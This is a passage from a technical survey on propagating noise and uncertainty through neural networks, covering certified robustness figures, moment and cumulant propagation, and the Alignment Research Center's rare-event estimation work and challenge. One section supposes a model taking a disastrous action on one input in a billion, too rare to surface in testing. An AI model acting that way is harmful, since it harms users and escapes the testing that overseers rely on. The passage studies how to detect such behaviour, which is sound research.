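| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 53.69% | 35.84% | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues |
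| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 39.75% | 30.67% | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues |

Progress has been slow for large boxes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than four percentage points since Gowal and colleagues' 32.04%, and well-tuned plain IBP is within half a point of the best result. Kaulen and colleagues saw gaps of about that size between training runs that differed only in random seed. They also warn that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

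Most of the accuracy lost at 8/255 comes from making the network provable rather than robust. In *CTBENCH*, the best adversarially trained network had an ordinary accuracy of 78.95% and withstood a strong attack on 42.48% of the images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. AD-CERT loses another 25 points of ordinary accuracy to obtain its proofs.

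A better verifier would help little here. The AD-CERT network withstands attacks on 36.69% of the images, less than one point above its certified accuracy, so it can be fooled on nearly all the images the verifier fails to certify. SortNet, a different architecture whose output can never change by more than its input does, does better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%, well below AD-CERT.

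## Approximating activations by Gaussian distributions

For random disturbances, such as noise in a camera sensor, the distribution of the output is often more useful than its guaranteed range. Moment propagation estimates this distribution in one run. It gives every neuron a mean and a variance, which measures the spread around the mean. The more accurate versions also give every pair of neurons a covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

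### The rules for one layer

Let μ be the vector of means that enters a linear layer, and Σ the matrix with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The layer Wx + b turns them into

Wμ + b and WΣWᵀ.

Both formulas are exact for any distribution with a finite variance, and for jointly Gaussian inputs they describe the outputs completely.

For ReLU, let z be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. Write φ(t) for the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) for the area under it to the left of t. Then

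mean of ReLU(z) = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

mean of ReLU(z)² = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

and the variance is the second line minus the square of the first. To derive the first line, write z = μ + σt, where t is a standard Gaussian. ReLU keeps only the values with t above −μ/σ, which have probability Φ(μ/σ), so the constant μ contributes μΦ(μ/σ). The term σt contributes σφ(μ/σ), because the integral of tφ(t) from −μ/σ upwards is φ(μ/σ).

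The method then replaces the distribution of the ReLU outputs with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, and moves on to the next layer. Wright, Nakahira and Moura trace the ReLU formulas to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024). They also give the usual justification for the replacement, which is that the next ReLU receives a weighted sum of many activations, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to be close to Gaussian even if the terms are not. The approximation works best in wide layers whose neurons depend only weakly on one another.

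### The example with a standard Gaussian input

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), which depend on each other completely. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, p and q each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so y has mean 0.798, which is correct.

The variance of p + q is the sum of their variances, 0.682, plus twice their covariance. One of p and q is always 0, so the mean of their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The true variance is therefore 0.682 − 0.318 ≈ 0.363. Treating p and q as independent omits the covariance and gives 0.682.

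The last step replaces y with a Gaussian:

| | Covariance ignored | Covariance kept | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of y | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Variance of y | 0.682 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Probability that y < 0 | 17% | 9% | 0 |
| Probability that y > 3 | 0.0038 | 0.00013 | 0.0027 |

Even with the right mean and variance, the Gaussian underestimates the probability of values above 3 by a factor of about 20. The version that ignores the covariance comes closer here, but only by accident, because its excess variance compensates for the Gaussian's thin tail.

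In a deeper network, an error in the tail of one layer's distribution can cause an error in the mean of the next layer. Suppose the next layer contains the neuron ReLU(y − 3), which responds only to unusually large values of y. Its true mean is 0.00076, but the fitted Gaussian gives 0.000019, which is about 40 times too small. To describe the lopsided shape of y, an analysis must also track third and higher cumulants.

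Ignoring dependence can make the estimated variance too large or too small, whereas in interval arithmetic it can only widen the result. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give an example in which m hidden neurons all copy x, which has variance 1, and the output is their average. The output equals x, so its variance is also 1, but treating the copies as independent gives a variance of 1/m.

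### Computing the covariances

In 2018, Gast and Roth trained networks on uncertain inputs using only means and variances, because there was no general exact formula for the covariance of two activations at the time. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs. Including covariances requires computing the product WΣWᵀ, which takes on the order of n³ multiplications for a layer of n neurons, compared with n² for an ordinary run.

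Wright and colleagues express the covariance as an infinite series. Let ρ be the correlation between two inputs z₁ and z₂, which is their covariance divided by σ₁σ₂, and let m₁⁽ᵏ⁾ be the k-th derivative of the mean of ReLU(z₁) with respect to μ₁. Then

Cov(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)) = Σₖ (ρᵏ/k!) · σ₁ᵏm₁⁽ᵏ⁾ · σ₂ᵏm₂⁽ᵏ⁾, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first derivative is Φ(μ/σ), the second is φ(μ/σ)/σ, and each later one is φ(μ/σ) times a polynomial. The same series works for other activation functions whose mean has these derivatives.

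In the example, the two inputs are x and −x, so ρ = −1. The first term is −0.25, the second adds 0.080, the third is 0, and the fourth adds 0.007. After four terms the covariance is −0.164, which gives y a variance of 0.354 instead of the exact 0.363. The series converges most slowly when ρ is 1 or −1, because the powers of ρ don't shrink then. With ρ = 0.5, unit variances and means between −5 and 5, Wright and colleagues found that four terms leave an error of at most 0.0004. An approximation that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019 was off by up to 0.116.

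Kuang and Lin replace the series with closed formulas for ReLU, GELU, sine and two step-like functions. For two ReLUs whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the formula reduces to

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π/2 + arcsin ρ) − 1) / 2π.

At ρ = −1 this is −1/(2π), or −0.159, as above. For other means, the formula contains the probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given values, which Kuang and Lin compute with a short numerical integral. They present the covariance formulas as new, though for ReLU they point to another derivation in Bengt Muthén's 1990 paper on censored data, where values below a cut-off are treated as equal to the cut-off.

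Their method also covers residual layers, which add a linear function of the layer's input to the activations. This requires one more quantity, the covariance between an activation and an input that bypasses it. For ReLU it is

Cov(ReLU(z₁), z₂) = Cov(z₁, z₂) · Φ(μ₁/σ₁).

The function |x| = ReLU(2x) − x can serve as a test. For a standard Gaussian x, ReLU(2x) has variance 4 · 0.341 = 1.363 and its covariance with x is 2 · ½ = 1. The variance of the difference is therefore 1.363 + 1 − 2 · 1 = 0.363, which matches the true variance of |x|, whereas ignoring the covariance would give 2.363.

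For any network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian input, these rules give the exact mean and variance of the output. With more layers, the Gaussian replacement introduces errors, and Kuang and Lin give an example where the error can be arbitrarily large. A first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. A second neuron takes this output and returns α if it exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it always returns 0. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the estimated mean is about 0.023α.

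Exact moment matching for softmax, and therefore for attention, is still an open problem. The formulas above are for functions that act on each value separately, but each softmax output depends on all the inputs.

### Replacing ReLU with a straight line

A simpler approach treats ReLU as a straight line near the mean of its input. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, pass the distribution on unchanged if its mean is at least 0, and otherwise replace it with exactly 0. The means are then the values the network computes in an ordinary run, which makes the method easy to apply to already trained networks.

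The covariances also become simpler. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output of the whole network changes with each input. The covariance matrix of the outputs is JΣJᵀ, so the method doesn't need covariance matrices for the hidden layers. Computing J takes about as many runs as the network has inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer.

Linearisation works well if the noise stays on one side of the kinks. For x with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, it gives |x| the same mean and standard deviation as x, which is almost exactly right. It fails for the standard Gaussian, whose mean lies on the kink. The two routes from x to |x| have slopes 1 and −1, which cancel, so linearisation gives |x| mean 0 and variance 0. The correct values are 0.798 and 0.363.

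Petersen and colleagues nevertheless prove that their rule is the best Gaussian approximation for a single ReLU in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This measure compares the shapes of the curves rather than their means. After one ReLU on a standard Gaussian, the total variation error is 0.50 for the linearised version and 0.54 for the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance. But the linearised version has a much less accurate mean, 0 instead of 0.399.

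Linearisation can also handle Cauchy noise, which moment matching cannot. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values so often that it has no mean or variance, only a centre and a scale. Weighted sums of independent Cauchy variables are again Cauchy, and a linear layer acts on them by

new centre = Wc + b

new scale = |W|γ,

where c is the vector of centres and γ the vector of scales. This is the interval rule with the scale in place of the radius, and it has the same dependency problem if we apply it layer by layer. Using |J|γ for the whole network avoids this.

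### Tests against sampling

Wright and colleagues compared their estimates with 75,000 samples for each of 200 input distributions. On random networks with four or eight layers, the sampled variance was on average 0.7% to 1.6% higher than the estimated variance. On a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the average difference was at most 0.9% for each of the ten outputs. An earlier method, which approximates the network by a simpler one, was off by 38% to 73% on the same outputs.

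Petersen and colleagues trained networks with four ReLU layers to classify iris flowers from a few measurements, then added Gaussian noise to the inputs. They scored each approximation by how much of the true output distribution it covers, with 1 for a perfect match, and estimated the true distribution from a million samples. In this test, moment matching with covariances uses the approximate method from 2019.

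| Standard deviation of the noise | Linearised, with covariances | Moment matching, with covariances | Linearised, variances only | Moment matching, variances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.224 | 0.219 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.531 | 0.219 | 0.170 |

Keeping the covariances matters far more here than the choice of ReLU rule, but it takes much more time on larger networks. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, one pass through the training images took 251 seconds with linearised covariances, compared with 28.5 seconds for variances only and about 10 seconds for an ordinary run. The 2019 method was too slow to test.

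Kuang and Lin found a much larger advantage for moment matching. They built 36 networks with three inputs, some with five hidden layers of 400 neurons and others with 20 layers of 100, and tested each with input noise of variance 0.01, 1 and 100. They estimated the true output distributions from 20 batches of 65,536 samples. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. At the largest variance, the error of linearisation was typically 340 times that of exact moment matching. The error of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few well-chosen inputs, was 33 or 2,000 times that of moment matching, depending on the version. Even at the smallest variance, moment matching beat linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

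The two experiments use different reference distributions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Petersen and colleagues compared each approximation with the true output distribution. Kuang and Lin compared it with the Gaussian that has the true mean and variance, so their KL figures measure only how accurate the mean and variance are, and a method could score perfectly while getting the tails wrong.

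Kuang and Lin also prove how fast the error shrinks as the input noise decreases. Once the noise is small enough, halving every input's standard deviation reduces the error of moment matching by a factor of about 16, and usually reduces that of linearisation by a factor of about 4. The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also doesn't give a numerical error bound for a particular network, so certified bounds require other methods.

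On their wider networks, moment matching took 88 milliseconds and 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds. This comparison overstates moment matching's speed advantage if a rough answer is enough. In 88 milliseconds the same computer could run about 3,200 samples, enough to estimate the mean to within about 2% of a standard deviation.

### Uncertain weights

So far the weights have been fixed and the input random. In a Bayesian neural network the weights also have distributions, because limited training data leave many values plausible. To make a prediction, people usually draw many sets of weights, run the network with each and look at the spread of the outputs.

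For the first layer, the input x is a list of fixed numbers. If the weights and biases are independent Gaussians, each neuron's weighted sum is exactly Gaussian, with

mean = Σⱼ W̄ⱼxⱼ + b̄

variance = Σⱼ Var(Wⱼ)xⱼ² + Var(b),

where bars mark means. In later layers the activations are random too. The covariance matrix is then W̄ΣW̄ᵀ, the earlier formula with mean weights, plus an extra variance for each neuron i:

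Σⱼ Var(Wᵢⱼ)(μⱼ² + Σⱼⱼ) + Var(bᵢ).

Here μⱼ² + Σⱼⱼ is the mean square of activation j. These means and covariances are still exact if the weights are independent of the activations, but the distribution is no longer Gaussian even before the ReLU, because a product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

The example shows how much the source of the randomness matters. Suppose instead that x is fixed at 0.5 and the two first-layer weights are independent Gaussians with means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The inputs to the ReLUs then have means 0.5 and −0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and y has mean 0.504 and variance 0.060. Adding the variances of p and q is now correct because the two neurons depend on different weights, whereas before they both depended on the random x.

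A single run that propagates means and variances can replace the many runs that sampling needs, which makes Bayesian neural networks practical on small devices. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) reports a speedup of about a hundredfold on ARM processors, the type found in phones, partly from tuning the code for the processor. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, uses the same approach and reports speedups of several orders of magnitude over a simple sampling implementation.

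Propagating distributions more accurately does not necessarily improve predictions. When Wright and colleagues used their series to train Bayesian networks on nine standard datasets, the results improved only slightly on average and sometimes got worse. Kuang and Lin point out that training can adjust the weights to compensate for a biased rule, so good predictions are weak evidence that the computed distributions are right.

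They therefore trained their networks by sampling and only then compared the propagation rules with a million samples from the finished network. They did this for 11 datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. On the two datasets they highlight, Parkinson's disease and concrete strength, the series became more accurate with each added term, and the exact formulas were more accurate still.

### Carrying the whole distribution

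With uncertain weights and a fixed input, it is possible to avoid the Gaussian replacement altogether. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, describe each neuron by the function

ψ(t) = mean of e^(itz), where i is the square root of −1.

This characteristic function determines the distribution of z completely. For a sum of independent variables, the characteristic functions simply multiply, and multiplying z by a constant a changes ψ(t) to ψ(at). ReLU keeps the positive values and moves everything else to 0, so its rule is

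ψ_ReLU(t) = ψ₊(t) + P(z ≤ 0),

where ψ₊ is the contribution of the positive values to the mean. A standard integral, the Hilbert transform, extracts ψ₊ from ψ. For Gaussian z, the result has a closed formula.

For a layer of ReLUs with random weights, the method computes ψ_ReLU for each neuron, rescales it by the neuron's output weight and multiplies the results. An inverse Fourier transform turns the product into a probability curve. The method assumes independent neurons but not Gaussian weights. For a fixed x = 0.5 and random weights, it would give the exact distribution of y in the example. For a random x, it would treat p and q as independent and return a distribution with variance 0.682. It also handles only one random layer, because neurons in a second layer would share random inputs.

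Thompson and colleagues used the method to find where Gaussian approximations fail. They trained networks with one ordinary hidden layer followed by one with random weights to predict the energy use of buildings, and varied the width of both layers from 8 to 256 neurons. For each width they trained 20 networks and applied all the propagation methods to the same weights. The Gaussian methods got the means right but underestimated the tails. At 128 neurons, the 2019 method's total variation error averaged 0.017 but reached 0.064 on the worst input. Many Bayesian neural networks in standard benchmarks have only 50 neurons per layer, and at that size the outputs are noticeably non-Gaussian.

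The errors are largest where training data are scarce. In another test, the network had to learn a sine curve from 30 points, none of them between −1 and 1. All the methods matched the estimates from 100,000 samples outside this gap, but the Gaussian methods underestimated the uncertainty inside it.

The most extreme result is for French motor insurance, where the network predicts the logarithm of the average claim. A small error in the tail of its output therefore becomes a huge error in the probability of a large claim. For a driver with a poor record, the 2019 method made a claim above €80,000 about 10⁸ times too unlikely, and so did sampling with 1,000 sets of weights. It took 10¹¹ samples to match the characteristic-function result. This agreement confirms that the probability was calculated correctly from the network, but not that such claims are really that common. The characteristic-function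 method also predicted unseen claims better than its competitors. It gave them a probability density typically about 7% higher than the 2019 method did, and the difference was much larger for the biggest claims.

The benefit is less clear for image classification. Thompson and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On photographs in 100 classes, their characteristic-function method had an error of 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for the next best method and 7.9% for the 2019 Gaussian method. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the Gaussian method did better, with an error of 1.5% compared with 2.5% for theirs.

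## Beyond the Gaussian: cumulant propagation compared with sampling

A Gaussian approximation keeps only means and covariances, so it misses the lopsided shape that ReLU gives a distribution. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track additional numbers that describe this shape and ask whether the resulting estimates are more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

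The test case is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. It has L hidden layers of n neurons each, ReLU activations and no biases. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

The algorithm is given the weights of one particular network and has to find the average of each output as the inputs vary. Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over random weights. That average would be 0 here, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be positive as negative, but a single network's outputs usually have nonzero averages over the inputs.

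Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, and each run takes about n² operations per layer. At a fixed depth, the total is of order n²/ε² operations.

### Cumulants in a linear layer

The numbers that Wu and colleagues track are cumulants. The first cumulant of a neuron is its mean μ, and the second is its variance, or its covariance with another neuron. The third cumulant of neurons i, j and k is

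κᵢⱼₖ = mean of (Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)(Xₖ − μₖ).

For a single neuron (i = j = k), this is typically positive if the distribution has a longer tail on the right. The fourth cumulant of a single neuron is the mean of (X − μ)⁴ minus 3σ⁴, which is what that mean would be for a Gaussian. One rule defines the cumulants of every order. The mean of a product equals a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. Two factors can stay apart or form one group, so

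mean of XᵢXⱼ = μᵢμⱼ + κᵢⱼ.

All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second are 0. If x is a standard Gaussian, the first four cumulants of |x| are 0.798, 0.363, 0.218 and 0.115.

A linear layer acts on third cumulants by

new κᵢⱼₖ = Σ WᵢₐWⱼᵦW_kc κₐᵦ꜀, summed over all a, b and c,

and on other orders in the same way, with one factor of W for each index. This is exact for any distribution whose cumulants exist. For second cumulants it is the familiar WΣWᵀ.

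The rule also explains why a few orders can be enough in a wide network. Suppose a neuron adds n independent, identically distributed activations, each multiplied by 1/√n. The sum has the same variance as one activation, but its third cumulant is √n times smaller and its fourth is n times smaller. With 256 activations, these factors are 16 and 256. Activations in a real layer are not independent, but in a wide random network they depend on one another only weakly.

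### Hermite expansions for the activation

ReLU has no such simple rule, so Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first four are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t.

If t is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones has mean 0. For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expansion is

ReLU(z) = Σₖ (cₖ/k!) · σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ),

where cₖ is the mean of ReLU(z) · Heₖ((z − μ)/σ) for Gaussian z, divided by σᵏ. These coefficients are the derivatives that appear in Wright and colleagues' covariance series. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the first three terms give

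ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

This quadratic has the smallest mean squared error of any quadratic when z is a standard Gaussian. It is almost exact at z = 2 and z = −2, but at z = 0 it gives 0.2 instead of 0.

If z is not Gaussian, its higher cumulants change the mean of the activation:

mean of ReLU(z) = c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

The term c₀ is the Gaussian answer. The later terms contain higher cumulants and products of cumulants. In the example, the Gaussian approximation made the mean of ReLU(y − 3) about 40 times too small. The first two corrections recover part of the difference:

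| Terms included | Mean of ReLU(y − 3) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 0.000019 |
| With κ₃ | 0.00020 |
| With κ₃ and κ₄ | 0.00034 |
| Truth | 0.00076 |

The result is still less than half the true value, because a few cumulants describe the far tail poorly and y is a sum of just two activations rather than hundreds.

A longer formula of the same kind gives the cumulants that involve several neurons. Wu and colleagues draw each of its terms as a diagram in which links between neurons represent input cumulants. Only diagrams that connect all the neurons contribute. For two neurons with jointly Gaussian inputs, the formula reduces to Wright and colleagues' series.

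### Why repeated neurons need separate treatment

The algorithm has to cut this formula off somewhere, and the effect depends on whether the same neuron appears twice. For inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance C, Wright and colleagues' series is

0.25C + 0.080C² + 0.007C⁴ + …

In a wide random network, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n. For n = 256 this is 0.06, so the second term is only about 2% of the first, and this ratio shrinks as the network gets wider. But the variance of a single neuron is its covariance with itself, so C = 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and extra width does not reduce this error.

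Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the activation as well. The mean of ReLU(z)² gives the variance directly, without the series. At third order, the cumulant in which neuron i appears twice follows from

κᵢᵢⱼ = Cov(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2μᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

Power cumulants are cumulants of powers, such as Cov(Xᵢ², Xⱼ). If the highest order K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises the next order. For K = 1, this number is the average variance of the neurons.

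### The algorithm for K = 1 and K = 2

With K = 1, the algorithm starts with μ = 0 and an average variance of v = 1. At each layer it does the following:

1. Replace μ by Wμ.
2. Set each neuron's variance to σᵢ² = v · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².
3. If this is the last layer, return μ. Otherwise, compute aᵢ, the mean of ReLU(z), and bᵢ, the mean of ReLU(z)², for a Gaussian z with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ².
4. Replace μᵢ by aᵢ, and v by the average of bᵢ − aᵢ² over all neurons.

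The formulas for aᵢ and bᵢ are the ones from moment propagation. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps the whole covariance matrix Σ, which starts as the identity:

1. Replace μ by Wμ and Σ by WΣWᵀ.
2. If this is the last layer, return μ. Otherwise, compute aᵢ and bᵢ as before, using the variance Σᵢᵢ, and the slope cᵢ = Φ(μᵢ/√Σᵢᵢ).
3. Replace μᵢ by aᵢ, each variance Σᵢᵢ by bᵢ − aᵢ², and each covariance Σᵢⱼ by cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ.

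Both versions return the correct mean of 0.798 for the example, but step 3 gives the covariance of p and q as ½ · ½ · (−1) = −0.25 instead of −0.159. The rule is inaccurate here because it assumes correlations close to 0, and the inputs of the two neurons have a correlation of −1. Kuang and Lin's exact formula would give the right value, but Wu and colleagues show that it would barely improve the estimates for wide random networks.

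### What the theorems promise

With cumulants up to order K, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ at a fixed depth. Sampling would need about nᴷ runs to match this, for a total of about nᴷ⁺² operations. The basic cumulant propagation algorithm takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations, because it multiplies a table of nᴷ cumulants by weight matrices.

For K ≥ 3, a factorised version stores the same information in about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers and returns the same answer in about nᴷ operations. For n = 256 and K = 3, it stores a small multiple of 65,536 numbers instead of a table of 16.8 million entries.

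The theorems cover any target error ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Since K has to be a whole number, the algorithm may have to use a slightly higher order than the target requires, which can multiply the work by up to n. After allowing for this, the guarantees are:

| Method | Operations for a squared error of order ε² |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
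| Factorised, if ε² is at most of order 1/n² | n/ε² |

The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so they do not cover ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend them. The error is averaged over random networks, so the method could still fail badly on a few of them. The hidden constants also grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the depth and n is the width. If so, doubling the depth at K = 3 makes this bound eight times larger, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase.

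### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 neurons per layer. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples per network. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the squared error of the factorised versions was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes increased the error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

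The FLOP counts leave out repeated work that better code could avoid. In actual running time, the current code is often slower than sampling.

The method had to treat repeated neurons separately to compete with sampling. Without power cumulants and the extra number for odd K, its error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. Results for GELU and tanh resembled those for ReLU.

### Estimating rare events

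In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used four hidden layers of width 256 and K = 3, which took about as many FLOPs as drawing N = 5,695 samples.

Sampling does badly when the probability p is far below 1/N. Most sets of N samples contain no events and give an estimate of 0, and a set that contains one event gives 1/N, which is far too high. The typical relative error is about 1/√(Np). At p = 1/(100N), or roughly two in a million, this is 1,000%, compared with 100% for always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for such probabilities. It beat all the other methods tested down to probabilities almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

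The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so they can replace sampled losses in training. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They tested it by training a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar number of FLOPs per step. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate as training makes the student less random. Both networks were also very narrow, and the method works worst on narrow networks.

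### Why ARC wants to do without samples

Wu and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent advanced AI systems from acting against human intentions. ARC's main concern here is dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests or training. If a model takes a disastrous action on one input in a billion, ordinary training may never encounter that action and so cannot teach the model to avoid it. The action could still become common once people use the model in new circumstances. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that training on estimates derived from the weights could make such an action less likely without producing an example of it.

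ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain over sampling with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the combined event would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

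Such an estimate can go wrong by missing dependencies between the conditions. In the example, if one unusual input in a billion made all three conditions true at once, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. A training method that relies on these estimates therefore needs a way to find the dependencies that matter.

ARC conjectures that an estimator with the right information about a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network there should be an explanation, no longer than a constant times the list of weights, from which an estimator can find the average output with

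time ≤ constant · (1/ε²) · (time for one run)

squared error ≤ ε² · (variance of the output).

Sampling with 1/ε² runs takes the same time and gives the same accuracy. The explanation would be input for a computer program, and people might understand it no better than the network itself.

As stated so far, the conjecture has a trivial solution, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network an additional input c and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random values of c. There are usually too many values for a short explanation to list all the answers. Another version requires that finding the explanation take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor. Without this condition, a suitable explanation might exist but be impossible to find in practice.

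The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC says it has not formally defined. Roughly, it means deducing the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network has n input bits, its average output is 0 according to an explanation of its structure, and its output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate an average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results give no structural reason for other inputs to produce the same output.

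The missing definition makes the conjecture hard to test, because if a mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can attribute this to an incomplete explanation. The conjecture also implies, surprisingly, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, as Wu and colleagues note.

### Trained networks and real inputs

Random networks are the easiest case for this method, because their deviations from a Gaussian are mostly small and of low order. Training can create large deviations of high order. For example, ten particular neurons might be active together only in one rare but important situation. A full table of tenth-order cumulants for 256 neurons would have about 10²⁴ entries, so an algorithm would need a way to choose in advance which ones to track.

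ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" that each training step updates. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. Wu and colleagues expect that analysing networks designed by an adversary would also require information about how the adversary chose the weights.

The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Gaussian noise and some simulated environments have one, but there is none for photographs or the questions people ask a chatbot. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or as the allowed error shrinks while the width stays fixed.

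### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants write programs for the same estimation problem. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to use no sampling. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error in the last layer times the share of the computing budget used, which is counted as at least 10%. Above that minimum, plain sampling gets the same score with any number of samples, because doubling the number halves the squared error and doubles the computation.

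The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 increased the depth to 32 layers. Its budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs per network. The scores below come from public leaderboards, but a separate test on new networks decides the prizes.

Sampling did best in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the leading methods tended to be variations on it. The most successful ones that entrants described used a fixed set of inputs spread evenly over a sphere. This works because a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score 4.2 times better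 than plain sampling with such a set. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the methods in August, when the phase closed. These are some of the results:

| Method | Type | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, even inputs with an analytic correction | Mixed | 0.91 | jamesrahenry |
| kaileh57, even inputs | Sampling | 0.97 | jamesrahenry |
| skye_nygaard, even inputs | Sampling | 1.55 | skye_nygaard |
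| Plain sampling | Sampling | 6.47 | skye_nygaard |
| Team Puffi, compressed cumulants | Analytic | 16.5 | jamesrahenry |

ARC's rough test for whether a method is "mechanistic" is whether it avoids random sampling. A method that uses a fixed set of evenly spread inputs passes this test, yet it still runs the network on examples and generalises from them.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes another purely analytic entry, which scored 19.5 × 10⁻⁷, about three times worse than plain sampling. Tracking the full table of third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the computation budget, so Pepper used a smaller table and trained corrections. With the true means and covariances supplied at every layer, a version of the method would have beaten sampling by a factor of 4.7 at equal computation. The final step was therefore accurate enough, and most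 of the error came from its inputs.

*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) tested ARC's own algorithm at this depth. With K = 3, its squared error was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ after four layers but about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ after 32, almost 300 times larger. Each layer adds a new error to the means and passes on earlier errors almost undiminished.

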